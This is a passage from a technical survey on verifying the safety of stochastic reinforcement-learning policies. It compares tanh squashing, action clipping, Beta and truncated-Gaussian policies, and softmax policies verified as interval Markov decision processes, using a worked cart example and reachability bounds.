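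If the interval reaches the flat parts of tanh on both sides, the cut-off removes almost none of the action range. For a mean of 0, the remaining actions cover 99% of the range once zσ exceeds about 2.65, which at this z means σ above 0.65. A longer run or more motors would lower the threshold for σ, because they require a larger z. But if the whole interval lies in one flat part, as with a mean of 3 and σ = 0.1, tanh removes nearly all the noise, and the bound is much tighter than it would be without squashing.

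SAC's entropy bonus rewards randomness, which makes narrow action intervals harder to obtain. Haarnoja and colleagues found that when rewards were small compared with the bonus, the policy became nearly uniform over its range. Such a policy can't be usefully bounded by cutting off its tails unless the cut excludes an unacceptable amount of probability. Larger rewards made the policy nearly deterministic and so easier to bound, but it then explored too little and settled on poor behavior.

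### Enclosing tanh in a network verifier

The exact worst case was easy to find for the cart because its mean is a simple formula. For a neural policy, a verifier has to bound μ(x), σ(x) and tanh over a whole set of states. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses it to bound a network over small cells of the state space. Bounding tanh this way takes only two evaluations, one at each end of its input interval.

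The two end values are exact, but interval arithmetic bounds the position and the action separately, so it ignores the feedback from position to action, as the crude tool did on the noise-free cart. The radius would then follow r' = r + 0.1·tanh(zσ + r). For σ = 0.1, the radius would reach 1.63 at step 20 instead of 0.37, and the proof would fail at step 14.

Tools reduce this loss by enclosing tanh between two straight lines. A simple valid choice is to give both lines the smaller of tanh's slopes at the two ends of the interval. If that slope is λ, the tool writes tanh(y) as λy plus a bounded error. The term λy still depends on the state, so the analysis keeps part of the feedback. For σ = 0.1, this gives the cart a radius of 0.59 at step 20, which is looser than the exact 0.37 but still a valid bound. For σ = 0.5, one end of the interval always lies where tanh is nearly flat, so λ is close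 to zero and the radius is 2.05, almost as large as with no cut-off. Better-chosen lines or smaller sets would reduce the error, but no enclosure can bring the radius below the exact 1.60 at this cut-off.

Polynomials can follow the tanh curve more closely. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used POLAR, a tool that replaces each activation function with a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. The polynomial's variables stand for the uncertain inputs, so the analysis tracks how the action depends on those inputs through the layers. They used hidden layers of only 26 units to keep the analysis manageable, and verification took 2.5 seconds per state on average. Their uncertainty came from the robot's sensors, but a noise value ε between −z and z could enter as one more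 variable.

The tanh at the end of the policy does not amplify errors from earlier layers, because its slope never exceeds 1. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property to show that squashing cannot increase the distance between two policies. In verification, an overestimate of 0.1 in y therefore adds at most 0.1 to the bound on the action, and much less where tanh is flat.

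### When the network also produces σ

If the network outputs log σ, as in the common design that *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes, the tool must also enclose an exponential before it handles the tanh. The exponential curves upward, so its tightest straight upper bound over an interval is the line joining its endpoints. Between log σ = −3 and −1, that line gives 0.21 at the midpoint, while the true σ is 0.14.

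If the verifier can show only that the cart's σ is at most 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the radius at step 20 rises from 0.37 to 0.72, which is still safe but removes most of the margin.

Many implementations clamp log σ, replacing values outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This guarantees that σ is finite everywhere, but it helps a verifier only if the upper limit is low enough to keep zσ out of the flat parts of tanh. An upper limit of 2, for instance, allows σ to be as large as 7.4, at which the action interval is practically the whole range. Even if the bound on σ is very poor, tanh still keeps the action within [−1, 1].

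### How saturated trained policies are

Trained SAC policies often produce values of y that fall in the flat parts of tanh, which researchers call saturation. In *Beyond Distributions*, Lin (2025) collected values of y from a SAC policy, mainly late in training, and found that 46.4% of them fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05. There, y is beyond about ±2.18 and the action is beyond ±0.97. Lin was concerned that such small slopes weaken the training signal.

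The figure pools samples from many states, so it does not show whether a cut-off would give useful bounds. If μ were 0 in every state, σ would have to be about 3 to produce the figure, and a cut-off would be useless. The same share could also come from a policy with little noise whose mean is far from zero in about half the states, and the action intervals in those states would be very narrow. An analyst needs μ and σ for each state to tell these cases apart.

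Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, measured saturation on a cart that has to reach a target and nearly stop there as quickly as possible. The action sets the cart's acceleration, and the fastest solution is full thrust in one direction, then full thrust in the other. Across ten training runs, SAC came close to the best possible time. On average, 32% of its actions in evaluation had a magnitude of at least 0.9, and the average magnitude was 0.69.

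The actions of a policy like this are easy to bound where it thrusts strongly in one direction, but harder to bound near the switch, where a small change in state reverses the thrust. If the reachable set contains states on both sides of the switch, the action set covers nearly the whole range even without noise. Splitting the reachable set along the switch would help, provided the noise is small enough that it rarely reverses the thrust on its own.

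Training a policy to saturate more would not solve this. Shamass added a term to the training objective that kept pushing the mean toward the limits, and 99% of the actions then had an absolute value of at least 0.9. Such actions may be easier to enclose, but the policy no longer switched at the right time and reached the target in only 2% of the evaluation runs.

### Squashing with the error function

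Other S-shaped functions can replace tanh. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, used the error function, erf, which has the same range but is steeper in the middle and flattens out sooner. They tested it on diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise over several network evaluations. The two functions performed about equally on 20 simpler simulated control tasks, but erf did clearly better on four humanoid walking tasks.

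Because erf is also increasing, a verifier can compute the action interval the same way, as [erf(μ − zσ), erf(μ + zσ)]. But the slope of erf at 0 is about 1.13, so it can slightly amplify errors from earlier layers. If the cart used erf with the same mean and noise before squashing, its radius at step 20 would be 0.38 for σ = 0.1 and 1.68 for σ = 0.5, compared with 0.37 and 1.60 for tanh. A network trained with erf would learn a different mean and σ, so this small difference is not a reason to prefer tanh.

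Thilges and colleagues also compared the densities that tanh and erf produce near ±1. A Gaussian squashed by tanh always has a density that falls to zero at ±1. With erf, the density grows without bound there if σ² is above 0.5, and a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ² of exactly 0.5 becomes uniform. These differences don't affect an analysis that uses only the support, because the support is (−1, 1) in every case.

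Their third comparison concerns the distribution that y must have to produce a given distribution of actions. Under mild conditions, its tails shrink much faster with erf than with tanh. For uniform actions, for example, y stays within ±2.87 with probability 0.99995 under erf, but within ±5.30 with the same probability under tanh. Both ranges map to the same action interval, ±0.99995, so the bound on the actions does not change. The shorter range might still help a verifier, which would have to enclose erf over less of its domain than tanh.

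The diffusion policies would be much harder to bound than a Gaussian. In the main experiments, each action took 16 refinement steps, each with fresh noise. For a single action component over 20 control steps, the analyst would have to cut off 320 noise values instead of 20. That raises the cutoff z only from 4.06 to 4.66, but the verifier would also have to propagate the noise through the network 16 times per action.

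### Verifiers for sampled tanh policies

No published closed-loop verifier appears to handle policies that sample tanh-squashed Gaussian actions. The closest work, *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), trains policies with SAC and a scaled tanh, then makes them deterministic by using only the mean action for evaluation and verification. It proves that the state settles at the target for low-dimensional systems such as an inverted pendulum. It uses the mean because, with sampled actions, the state can settle only if the policy's noise vanishes at the target, and even then only with high probability.

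He and colleagues avoided sampled actions in a different way. Two of their baselines were originally extensions of SAC, but they rebuilt both on TD3, a related algorithm with a deterministic policy. POLAR's guarantee covers the actions the network can produce under bounded sensor error. The later collision check tries nine of those actions over one control interval, so He and colleagues don't present it as a proof of closed-loop safety.

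Verifiers for random plants may be the easiest to adapt. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) considers a deterministic neural policy in a plant with random disturbances. A sampled tanh policy with constant σ fits that form if the deterministic policy outputs μ(x) and the plant model includes the noise and the tanh. For the cart, this gives x' = x + 0.1·tanh(m + σε), where m is the policy's output. Because the noise is inside the tanh instead of being added to the state, the verifier has to average over ε after applying the tanh.

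## Proximal Policy Optimization: clipping actions to the actuator range

Soft Actor-Critic bounds its actions inside the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another widely used training algorithm, usually leaves that to the environment. The policy samples an ordinary Gaussian action, and code outside the network clips it, replacing any value beyond the actuator's range with the nearest limit. (PPO is also known for a "clipped" training objective, but that is something else: it keeps each update of the policy small.)

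### From the sample to the executed action

ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the usual set-up. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian, and log σ is a learned parameter that is the same for every state. It starts at 0, so σ starts at 1. A wrapper around the environment clips each sample, but the training data contain the unclipped value. For example, when all limits are ±1, the wrapper in Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, clips the command (5, −2, 0) to (1, −1, 0).

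Engineers mostly choose between clipping and tanh based on training performance. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They found that tanh performed slightly better overall and improved performance on one robot, HalfCheetah, by 30%. They suspected that most of the difference arose because tanh made actions smaller at the start of training.

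Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, give the distribution of the executed action. Between the limits its density is the Gaussian's, unchanged. All the probability beyond a limit collects in a lump on the limit itself. For a range of −1 to 1, the lumps are

P(u = −1) = Φ((−1 − μ)/σ) and P(u = 1) = 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/σ)

With σ = 0.5 they grow quickly as the mean moves away from the center:

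| Mean μ | Probability of exactly −1 | Probability strictly between | Probability of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 84.0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.003% | 99.997% |

An analysis that integrates only the density would miss the probability concentrated exactly at the actuator limits, which is 4.6% of the total at a mean of 0 and 16% at a mean of 0.5. Rescaling the density to make up for the loss would instead describe a truncated-Gaussian policy, which picks the exact limits with probability zero.

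### Why the clip belongs in the verified model

For the cart with σ = 0.5, ignoring the motor's limits is safe because it makes the computed set larger. For other plants it can produce a false proof. Suppose the cart were on a hilltop and tended to roll away from the target, with x' = 1.3x + 0.1u, and the policy's mean action were −4x. Without limits, the noise-free cart follows x' = 0.9x, like the original one, and always returns to the target. With limits of ±1, if the cart starts at 0.4, the policy outputs −1.6 but the motor applies −1, and the cart moves to 0.42. It drifts further out at every step and leaves the safe region at step 9.

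The model also has to add the noise before clipping. Adding it to the clipped mean still gives a valid bound, since clipping never moves two commands further apart, but the resulting set includes commands that the motor can't execute.

A limit that exists only in the simulator does not guarantee any bound on the physical machine's actions. If an engineer exports the network without the wrapper, the clip is lost and the hardware applies whatever limits it has. *SwingBot* (2026) reports such a case with a humanoid robot that swings by its arms. In simulation, the robot completed the task with or without clipping. But without clipping, the simulator could produce different torques for nearly the same joint positions, and this behavior did not transfer to the hardware controller. Transfer succeeded only when the engineers clipped the commands to joint limits measured on the physical robot.

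Fixed limits can also be wrong, because a motor delivers less torque as it spins faster. *OmniXtreme* (2026), on fast humanoid motion, reports that standard torque clipping ignores this effect and that the omission is a major source of error. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), which studies a one-legged robot that does flips, policies trained without a speed-dependent limit exploited torque-speed combinations that the real motor could not reach. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds limits on how fast the torque can change, as well as delays, and recommends calibrating all of these from measurements.

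A verifier can handle such a motor by making the limit a function of the state. If engineers know the limit only roughly, the analysis has to cover every possible value. On the hilltop, a cart that starts at 0.3 returns to the target if the motor delivers 1, but drifts away if it delivers only 0.8.

### The cart with clipping

With clipping alone, the cart's tube is the same as for tanh without a cut-off. It enters the unsafe region at step 10 and has a radius of 2.1 at step 20.

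Cutting off the noise at z standard deviations before the clip brings back some of the feedback. By the same reasoning as for tanh, a radius of r at one step gives the next radius:

r' = r + 0.1·min(1, zσ − r)

With z = 4.06 and σ = 0.1, no command reaches a limit, and the radius at step 20 is 0.37, the same as for the unclipped Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.70, slightly smaller than the 1.79 without motor limits and slightly larger than the 1.60 for tanh, which always gives a smaller command than clipping for the same positive input.

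For the noisier cart, the cut-off reduces the largest command only once the radius exceeds 1.03, after the tube has already touched the unsafe region. The proof still fails at step 10, even though the analysis uses the whole tail budget of 0.001. A smaller z could keep the tube safe, but the bound on the failure probability would be no better than the 0.39 obtained without the clip.

Clipping gives a command of exactly 1 positive probability, so the cart can reach the edge of this tube with positive probability. Ten such commands in a row take it from 0.1 to 1.1. With σ = 0.5, the probability of such a run is about 10⁻³¹, because the policy steers the other way throughout.

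### Writing the clip as two ReLU units

Network verifiers already know how to handle ReLU units, and two of them make a clip:

clip(u) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(u + 1))

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) appends these units to the network, so the rest of the analysis can stay the same. For a sampled policy, the input u would be μ(x) + σε, with ε between −z and z. The two units clip any single input exactly, but over a set of inputs the tool encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which can loosen the result. The paper recommends a horizontal lower line for both units, because a sloped one could let the computed action exceed the motor's limits.

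For the cart with σ = 0.1, all commands stay within ±0.78, where both units are exactly linear, so the tool gets the exact radius of 0.37. The simple enclosure of tanh gave 0.59 for the same noise. With σ = 0.5, commands can exceed the range on both sides. The horizontal lines then bound the action only by the constants −1 and 1, and the radius returns to 2.1.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) avoids the enclosing lines. A hybrid zonotope uses on/off variables to describe a set that can have several flat-sided pieces. The method represents a ReLU network exactly, with one such variable per unit. A clipped motor would add two per time step, or 40 for the cart's whole run, and a solver may have to search through the combinations. The method would recover the exact 1.70 for the noisier cart.

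Some designers prefer to build the actuator limit into the controller. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) ends its network with a tanh because separate input constraints would have made verification much more computationally demanding.

### Means far outside the range

Clipping's one advantage for a verifier is that it can remove the effect of the noise. If the mean is so far beyond a limit that every action in the truncated noise range is beyond it too, the executed action is exactly the limit. This is nearly the case with μ = 3, σ = 0.5 and z = 4.06. The clipped action then lies between 0.97 and 1, while tanh leaves a range of 0.75 to 1.

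The analyst can do slightly better by assigning the step's whole share of the tail budget, 0.00005, to the lower tail, because high values are clipped to 1 anyway. The cut-off is then 3.89 standard deviations, and every mean above 2.95 gives the single action 1. However, this condition must hold for all states in the current set, and a set that includes a state with a mean near 0 gets the full range again.

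Trained PPO policies can output means well outside the actuator range. *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports means as large as 3 to 5 in absolute value on HalfCheetah, where the limits are ±1. The paper attributes them to "boundary action bias", a tendency to choose actions at or near the limits whatever the task requires. Clipping makes such actions common from the start of training, so they make up much of the training data and the policy learns to use them more. PPO also updates on the unclipped samples, so it treats 2 and 3 as different actions although the motor executes both as 1, and it may keep pushing the mean outward.

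In this literature, "bias" can also mean an error in the average training gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) derives this error from the difference in value between an out-of-range action and the limit that replaces it. But if the environment does the clipping, the two actions have the same value, so the error is zero. Fujita and Maeda accordingly treat the usual gradient as correct on average but needlessly noisy, and their estimator reduces the noise. Lee and colleagues note that policies trained with this estimator still choose the limits about as often, so the bias they describe doesn't depend on an error in the average gradient.

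Training from recorded data can also lead a policy to produce actions outside the actuator range. In a toy example from *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a common training loss fitted a wide Gaussian to a target concentrated near −1, and a large share of the Gaussian's probability fell outside the range.

A large mean helps the verifier only if σ is small relative to it, and boundary action bias can slow the decrease in σ. Once most samples lie beyond a limit, changing σ hardly changes the executed actions, so training does little to reduce it. Lee and colleagues found that σ fell more slowly in policies whose actions were often at the limits.

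### What trained policies look like

In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether PPO policies act at their limits because σ is large or because the means have moved there. They trained a simulated skeleton to walk with 80 muscles, each of which accepts commands from 0 to 1. They computed how many commands fell within 0.05 of a limit on the states the trained policy visited, then repeated the calculation with σ set to zero and with the mean moved to the center.

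| Policy on the same states | Within 0.05 of a limit | Exactly at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 89.1% | 87.9% |
| σ set to zero | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Mean moved to the center | 77.5% | 75.6% |

Either cause alone would have been enough. Bypassing the simulated delay in muscle activation still left 87% of commands near a limit, so the muscle model was not responsible.

For most muscles, the reachable actions would run from 0 to 1, even though 82% of this policy's means lie outside that range. Its σ is typically about 2.2, more than twice the width of the range. Keeping the total tail mass of 80 muscles over a 1,000-step episode below 0.001 requires a cut-off of about 5.7 standard deviations. A mean would then have to lie more than 12 units outside the range for the noise to have no effect on the clipped action, and probably few do.

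He and colleagues then replaced clipping with tanh, but this alone didn't remove the problem. They also varied the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness as in Soft Actor-Critic. Many PPO programs compute the entropy of the Gaussian before squashing. This entropy is the sum of log σ over the action components plus a constant, so the bonus always pushes σ up and has no direct effect on the mean. Computing the entropy after squashing also pulls each mean toward the center, in proportion to the average of tanh(y). The share of commands near a limit was 71% with the bonus computed before squashing, 30% with no bonus, and 19% with the bonus computed after squashing.

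They repeated the experiment on a simulated dog that has to stand up, with 38 action components and a different PPO program. One additional version had no entropy bonus but a penalty on the squared mean. In the table, "near a limit" means an absolute value of at least 0.9. The action intervals are calculated for a component with the average size of μ and the typical σ, using the cart's cut-off of 4.06:

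| Training | Average size of μ | Typical σ | Near a limit | Action interval after cut-off | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before squashing | 1.30 | 0.85 | 45.6% | −0.97 to 1.00 | 471 |
| No entropy bonus | 0.96 | 0.27 | 23.6% | −0.13 to 0.97 | 464 |
| Penalty on squared mean | 0.48 | 0.22 | 2.5% | −0.39 to 0.88 | 465 |
| Entropy after squashing | 0.49 | 0.40 | 5.3% | −0.81 to 0.97 | 594 |

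Staying away from the limits evidently doesn't make a policy easier to verify. The policy without an entropy bonus was near a limit over four times as often as the one whose entropy bonus is computed after squashing, yet its action interval is much narrower. Its σ is smaller, and its larger means put more of the noise on the flat part of tanh. The policy with the best return has an interval that covers 89% of the range, although with three training runs per version, the differences in return are only suggestive.

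Switching the noise off does not always avoid the problem. On the walking task, the tanh policy trained with an entropy bonus computed before squashing had an average return of 13,829 when it sampled and 899 when it used only its mean. Without the bonus, the returns were 16,011 and 9,154. Petrazzini and Antonelo saw a similar drop in a car-racing game, where their clipped Gaussian policies scored 890.5 with sampling and 370.4 without. A proof about the mean action of such a policy would apply to a controller that performs much worse than the sampled policy.

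### The Beta policy

A policy can also sample from a distribution that has bounded support to begin with. The Beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1, and its density is

f(b) = Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α)·Γ(β)) · b^(α−1) · (1 − b)^(β−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The network outputs α and β, and u = 2b − 1 stretches the sample to the range −1 to 1. Petrazzini and Antonelo keep both parameters above 1, which gives the density a single peak and makes it fall to zero at the limits. In a lunar landing game, their sampled Beta policies averaged 273.6 points and the Gaussian ones 219.0. In the car-racing game, the Beta policy's success rate was 63% higher.

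A Beta policy needs no clipping, and the analysis doesn't have to discard any tail probability, but the policy's support is the entire actuator range, so the cart's radius is again 2.1. A verifier can still cut off the tails if it has bounds on α and β. The distribution shifts upward as α increases and downward as β increases, so the smallest α and largest β give the lowest action to keep, and the largest α and smallest β give the highest. The verifier also needs guaranteed bounds on the Beta distribution's quantiles, which have no formula as simple as μ + zσ.

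The gain again depends on the spread. For a Beta action with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, removing a tail mass of 0.00005 leaves actions within ±0.39, slightly less than the Gaussian's ±0.41. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the remaining actions extend to ±0.999. On the walking task, He and colleagues also trained a Beta policy, which was near a limit only 15% of the time and earned a slightly higher return than the clipped Gaussian. Its typical standard deviation was 0.14 on the muscle range of 0 to 1. For a muscle with that standard deviation and a mean of 0.5, the same cut would still leave an interval from 0.06 to 0.94.

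### The truncated-Gaussian policy

Lee and colleagues stay closer to the Gaussian. Their policy samples from a Gaussian restricted to the range and rescaled:

f(u) = φ((u − μ)/σ) / (σ·[Φ((1 − μ)/σ) − Φ((−1 − μ)/σ)])

where φ is the standard normal density. A tanh keeps μ itself between −1 and 1, because training becomes unstable if it leaves the range. They found that this policy avoids the limits too much, so they also tested a version that reduces σ as μ approaches a limit. With their preferred settings, the adjusted value is

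σ' = σ·(0.99·√(1 − μ²) + 0.01)

At the center σ is unchanged, and at a limit it shrinks to a hundredth.

They compared six policies on eight simulated robot tasks, all trained with PPO and with ten runs per task. On five of the tasks, the two policies that use clipping had roughly 10–30% of their actions beyond ±0.99, compared with about 0–2% for the bounded distributions. On four harder tasks with 38 or 61 action components, the figures were near 50% for the clipped Gaussian and almost 0% for both truncated versions. The overall score in the table is normalized over the eight tasks, and the returns for single tasks are for an initial σ of 0.5:

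| Policy | Overall score, initial σ = 0.5 | Overall score, initial σ = 1 | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.609 | 0.373 | 5,165 | 3,059 | 77.2 |
| Clipped, with Fujita and Maeda's gradient | 0.679 | 0.604 | 5,399 | 3,045 | 81.3 |
| Beta | 0.311 | not tested | 4,749 | 4,102 | 71.0 |
| tanh | 0.451 | 0.549 | 5,175 | 2,434 | 62.9 |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.554 | 0.435 | 5,216 | 2,074 | 59.7 |
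| Truncated, with adjusted σ | 0.747 | 0.812 | 5,554 | 3,599 | 72.5 |

The Beta policy came last overall here, unlike in Petrazzini and Antonelo's two games, but the best policy varied by task. Beta was the best on Humanoid. On Swimmer, where strong movements help, both clipped versions beat all the bounded ones at the smaller initial σ.

A verifier can treat the truncated Gaussian's support as the set of possible actions, leaving no tail mass to account for, or cut the tails further and add the removed mass to the failure probability. The rescaled density is correct here because the policy samples from it. For the cart with σ = 0.1, truncation at ±1 changes almost nothing, so the radius stays at 0.37. With σ = 0.5, cutting the tails further removes almost none of the range, and the tube enters the unsafe region at step 10, as with clipping.

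The plain and adjusted truncated Gaussians differ most when the policy's mean action is at full power. Because μ can't exceed 1, the plain version can't put nearly all its probability at the limit, as a clipped Gaussian can. At μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, removing a tail mass of 0.00005 still leaves actions from −0.93 to 1. The adjusted version has σ = 0.005 there, which keeps its actions between 0.98 and 1. The adjustment could therefore make the reachable sets far smaller for policies that often use full power. It does little for the cart, because the cart's mean action stays close to 0, where σ hardly changes.

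## Softmax policies as interval Markov decision processes: Bacci and Parker's verifier

A softmax policy chooses from a finite set of actions, so its distribution has no tails to cut off. The analyst can follow each action separately and track its probability, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions, a 20-step run has 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

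### Branching and merging on the cart

Suppose the cart's motor accepts only the commands −1, 0 and 1, and a softmax policy chooses among them with these logits:

1.5x for −1, 0 for 0, and −1.5x for 1

Near the target, the average command is again close to −x. The commands are noisier than in either Gaussian version because each of the three commands has probability one third at the target, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82.

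Each command moves the cart 0.1 to the left, 0.1 to the right, or not at all. The moves add up to the same total in any order, so after 20 steps the displacement is a multiple of 0.1 between −2 and 2. The 3.5 billion sequences therefore lead to only 41 displacements. Sequences with the same displacement shift the starting interval of ±0.1 to the same place, so the analysis can merge them. Nineteen of the 41 shifted intervals lie entirely within the safe region.

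Most plants lack this property. In a nonlinear system, pushing left and then right usually leads to a slightly different region than pushing right and then left. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), gives a long account of the method that Bacci and Parker published in 2022. The thesis uses a looser rule, under which the tool replaces a new region with one it has already visited if the old region entirely contains the new one.

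The rule is sound, because a bound that holds everywhere in the larger region also holds in the smaller one. But from then on the tool assumes the system could be anywhere in the larger region. A cart between 0 and 0.2 needs at least nine net moves to the right to fail. If the tool merges that interval into an earlier one from 0 to 0.9, two moves are enough for the cart to fail in the analysis.

### From regions to an interval model

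A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and one or more choices in each state, where each choice has a fixed probability distribution over the next state. A verifier that uses an MDP to bound a failure probability assumes the worst possible choice in every state.

An MDP is enough if the analyst knows the probabilities. In 2020, Bacci and Parker used one for deterministic policies whose actuators sometimes fail, with a fixed probability for each fault. For a softmax policy the probabilities depend on the state, and an abstract state, meaning a region that the verifier treats as a single state, contains infinitely many of them. For each action the verifier can give only a range that covers the whole region:

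π_L(ŝ, a) ≤ π(a | x) ≤ π_U(ŝ, a) for every state x in the region ŝ

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) is a model with probability ranges in place of exact probabilities. If two actions lead from ŝ to the same region, the model sums their lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds.

Bacci and Parker's tool builds this model starting from the initial states. For each region, it bounds the policy's action probabilities, and if the ranges are too wide, it splits the region into pieces. It then computes where each action takes each piece and labels the result as failed if it overlaps the unsafe states. It repeats the procedure on the new regions until it reaches the horizon.

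The regions are polyhedra whose sides can face only in directions the user fixes beforehand. With two state variables, directions along the axes give rectangles, and adding the diagonals gives octagons. More directions allow a closer fit but make every later computation slower.

The tool bounds the logits over a region using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit in the network has one such variable, equal to 0 if the unit passes its input on and 1 if it outputs zero. These variables allow the constraints to describe the network exactly. The tool solves two problems per logit, one for its highest value and one for its lowest, so a policy with three actions requires six problems per region.

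### Bounding the softmax

Linear constraints can't express the softmax, so the tool applies it afterward to the logit ranges. If logit i lies between l_i and u_i, the probability of action j is highest when its own logit is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

π_U(j) = exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ_{i≠j} exp(l_i))

Swapping u and l gives the lower bound. For three actions with logits in [1, 2], [0, 1] and [−1, 0], the first action's probability is at most e²/(e² + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.84 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.42.

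Both values are exact if the three logits can vary independently. Ordinary interval arithmetic would give much looser bounds, because it bounds the numerator and the denominator separately and so uses two different values of the same logit. Its upper limit for the first action is e²/(e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 1.81, which is not a valid probability. *FullCert* (2024), on certifying the training of neural networks, points out this flaw and removes it in the same way, using the fact that an action's softmax probability rises with its own logit and falls with the others.

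The formula in Bacci's thesis and in the preprint of the 2022 paper contains an error. It uses 1 − x_lb for the competing actions, where x_lb is the lower bound on the logit, but the sound choice is x_lb itself. In the example, this error sets the competing logits to 1 and 2 instead of 0 and −1, which gives an "upper bound" of 0.42 for an action whose probability can be as high as 0.84. It is probably a slip in the text, since 1 − x makes sense for a probability but not for a logit. The tool's reported results are guaranteed bounds only if its code used x_lb.

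Even the correct formula can be much too wide, because logits often move together. Suppose that across the region the three logits are 1 + t, t and −1 + t, with t anywhere between 0 and 1. They fill the same ranges as before, but the softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, so the probabilities never change:

| Action | Logit range | Probability range from the logit ranges | True probability |
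|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 2 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Third | −1 to 0 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.09 |

The remedy is to bound the differences between logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(ℓ_j) gives

π(j | x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠j} exp(ℓ_i(x) − ℓ_j(x)))

which depends only on differences. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, state the resulting bounds in this form and note that the analyst may know tighter limits on the differences than the separate ranges imply. In the example, the second logit is always exactly 1 below the first and the third exactly 2 below it, so both bounds on the first action's probability equal 0.67.

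Bacci and Parker's tool could obtain such limits with a small change, by maximizing ℓ_i − ℓ_j in the MILP instead of a single logit. With k actions, this means solving k(k − 1) problems instead of 2k. The tighter bounds would need no additional problems for three actions, since both counts are six, but for ten actions the count would rise from 20 to 90.

### Robust value iteration

Once the model is complete, the tool computes a failure bound for every region by working backward from the horizon, a procedure known as robust value iteration. Let V_k(ŝ) be the bound for k remaining steps. It is 1 for a failed region and 0 for any other region when no steps remain. Otherwise

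V_k(ŝ) = max over pieces j, max over p of Σ_a p_a · V_{k−1}(ŝ_{j,a})

where ŝ_{j,a} is the region that action a leads to from piece j of ŝ, and p is any set of action probabilities that lie within their ranges and add up to 1.

To find the worst p, the tool first gives every action its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the action that leads to the most dangerous region and moving to the next when an action reaches its upper bound. Suppose the three actions in the example lead to regions with failure bounds of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The third action gets its maximum of 0.21, the first stays at its minimum of 0.42, and the second receives the remaining 0.37. The resulting bound is 0.147, nearly double the 0.076 that the true probabilities would give, after a single step.

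Bacci and Parker prove by induction on k that V_k(ŝ) is never below the true failure probability P_k(x) of any state x in ŝ. With no steps left, the claim holds because the tool counts a region as failed if any part of it is unsafe. With k steps left, P_k(x) is the sum over actions of π(a | x) times the failure probability of the next state. By the induction hypothesis, V_{k−1} is at least each of those failure probabilities. The policy's actual probabilities at x lie within their ranges and add up to 1, so they are among the options the tool maximizes over.

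In that last step, the published proof instead sets every transition probability to its upper bound. These values generally don't sum to 1, so they don't form a distribution. In the example they sum to 1.52. Using the policy's actual probabilities, as above, fixes the proof without changing the theorem.

For the three-command cart, each of the 19 safe intervals becomes one abstract state. The command 1 has a probability between 0.28 and 0.38 in the interval around the target, and between 0.04 and 0.07 in the last safe interval on the right, from 0.8 to 1. Value iteration over 20 steps gives a failure bound of about 7·10⁻⁶, far below the budget of 0.001. An analysis of the support alone would fail at step 10, as it did for the tanh and clipped policies. Cutting off each step's tails gave a bound of 0.39 at best for the Gaussian cart with σ = 0.5, even though that cart is less noisy. The interval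 model does much better because it multiplies the probabilities along each path, so a long series of unlikely commands gets a very low probability.

The true failure probability is about 4·10⁻⁷ for the worst starting point, just to the right of the target, so the bound is roughly 16 times too high. Merging by displacement kept the intervals exact, but the model doesn't track where the cart is within an interval. A push to the right is most probable at the left end of an interval, where the cart is farthest from the limit on the right. At every step, the model combines that probability with the danger at the right end.

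### Splitting regions

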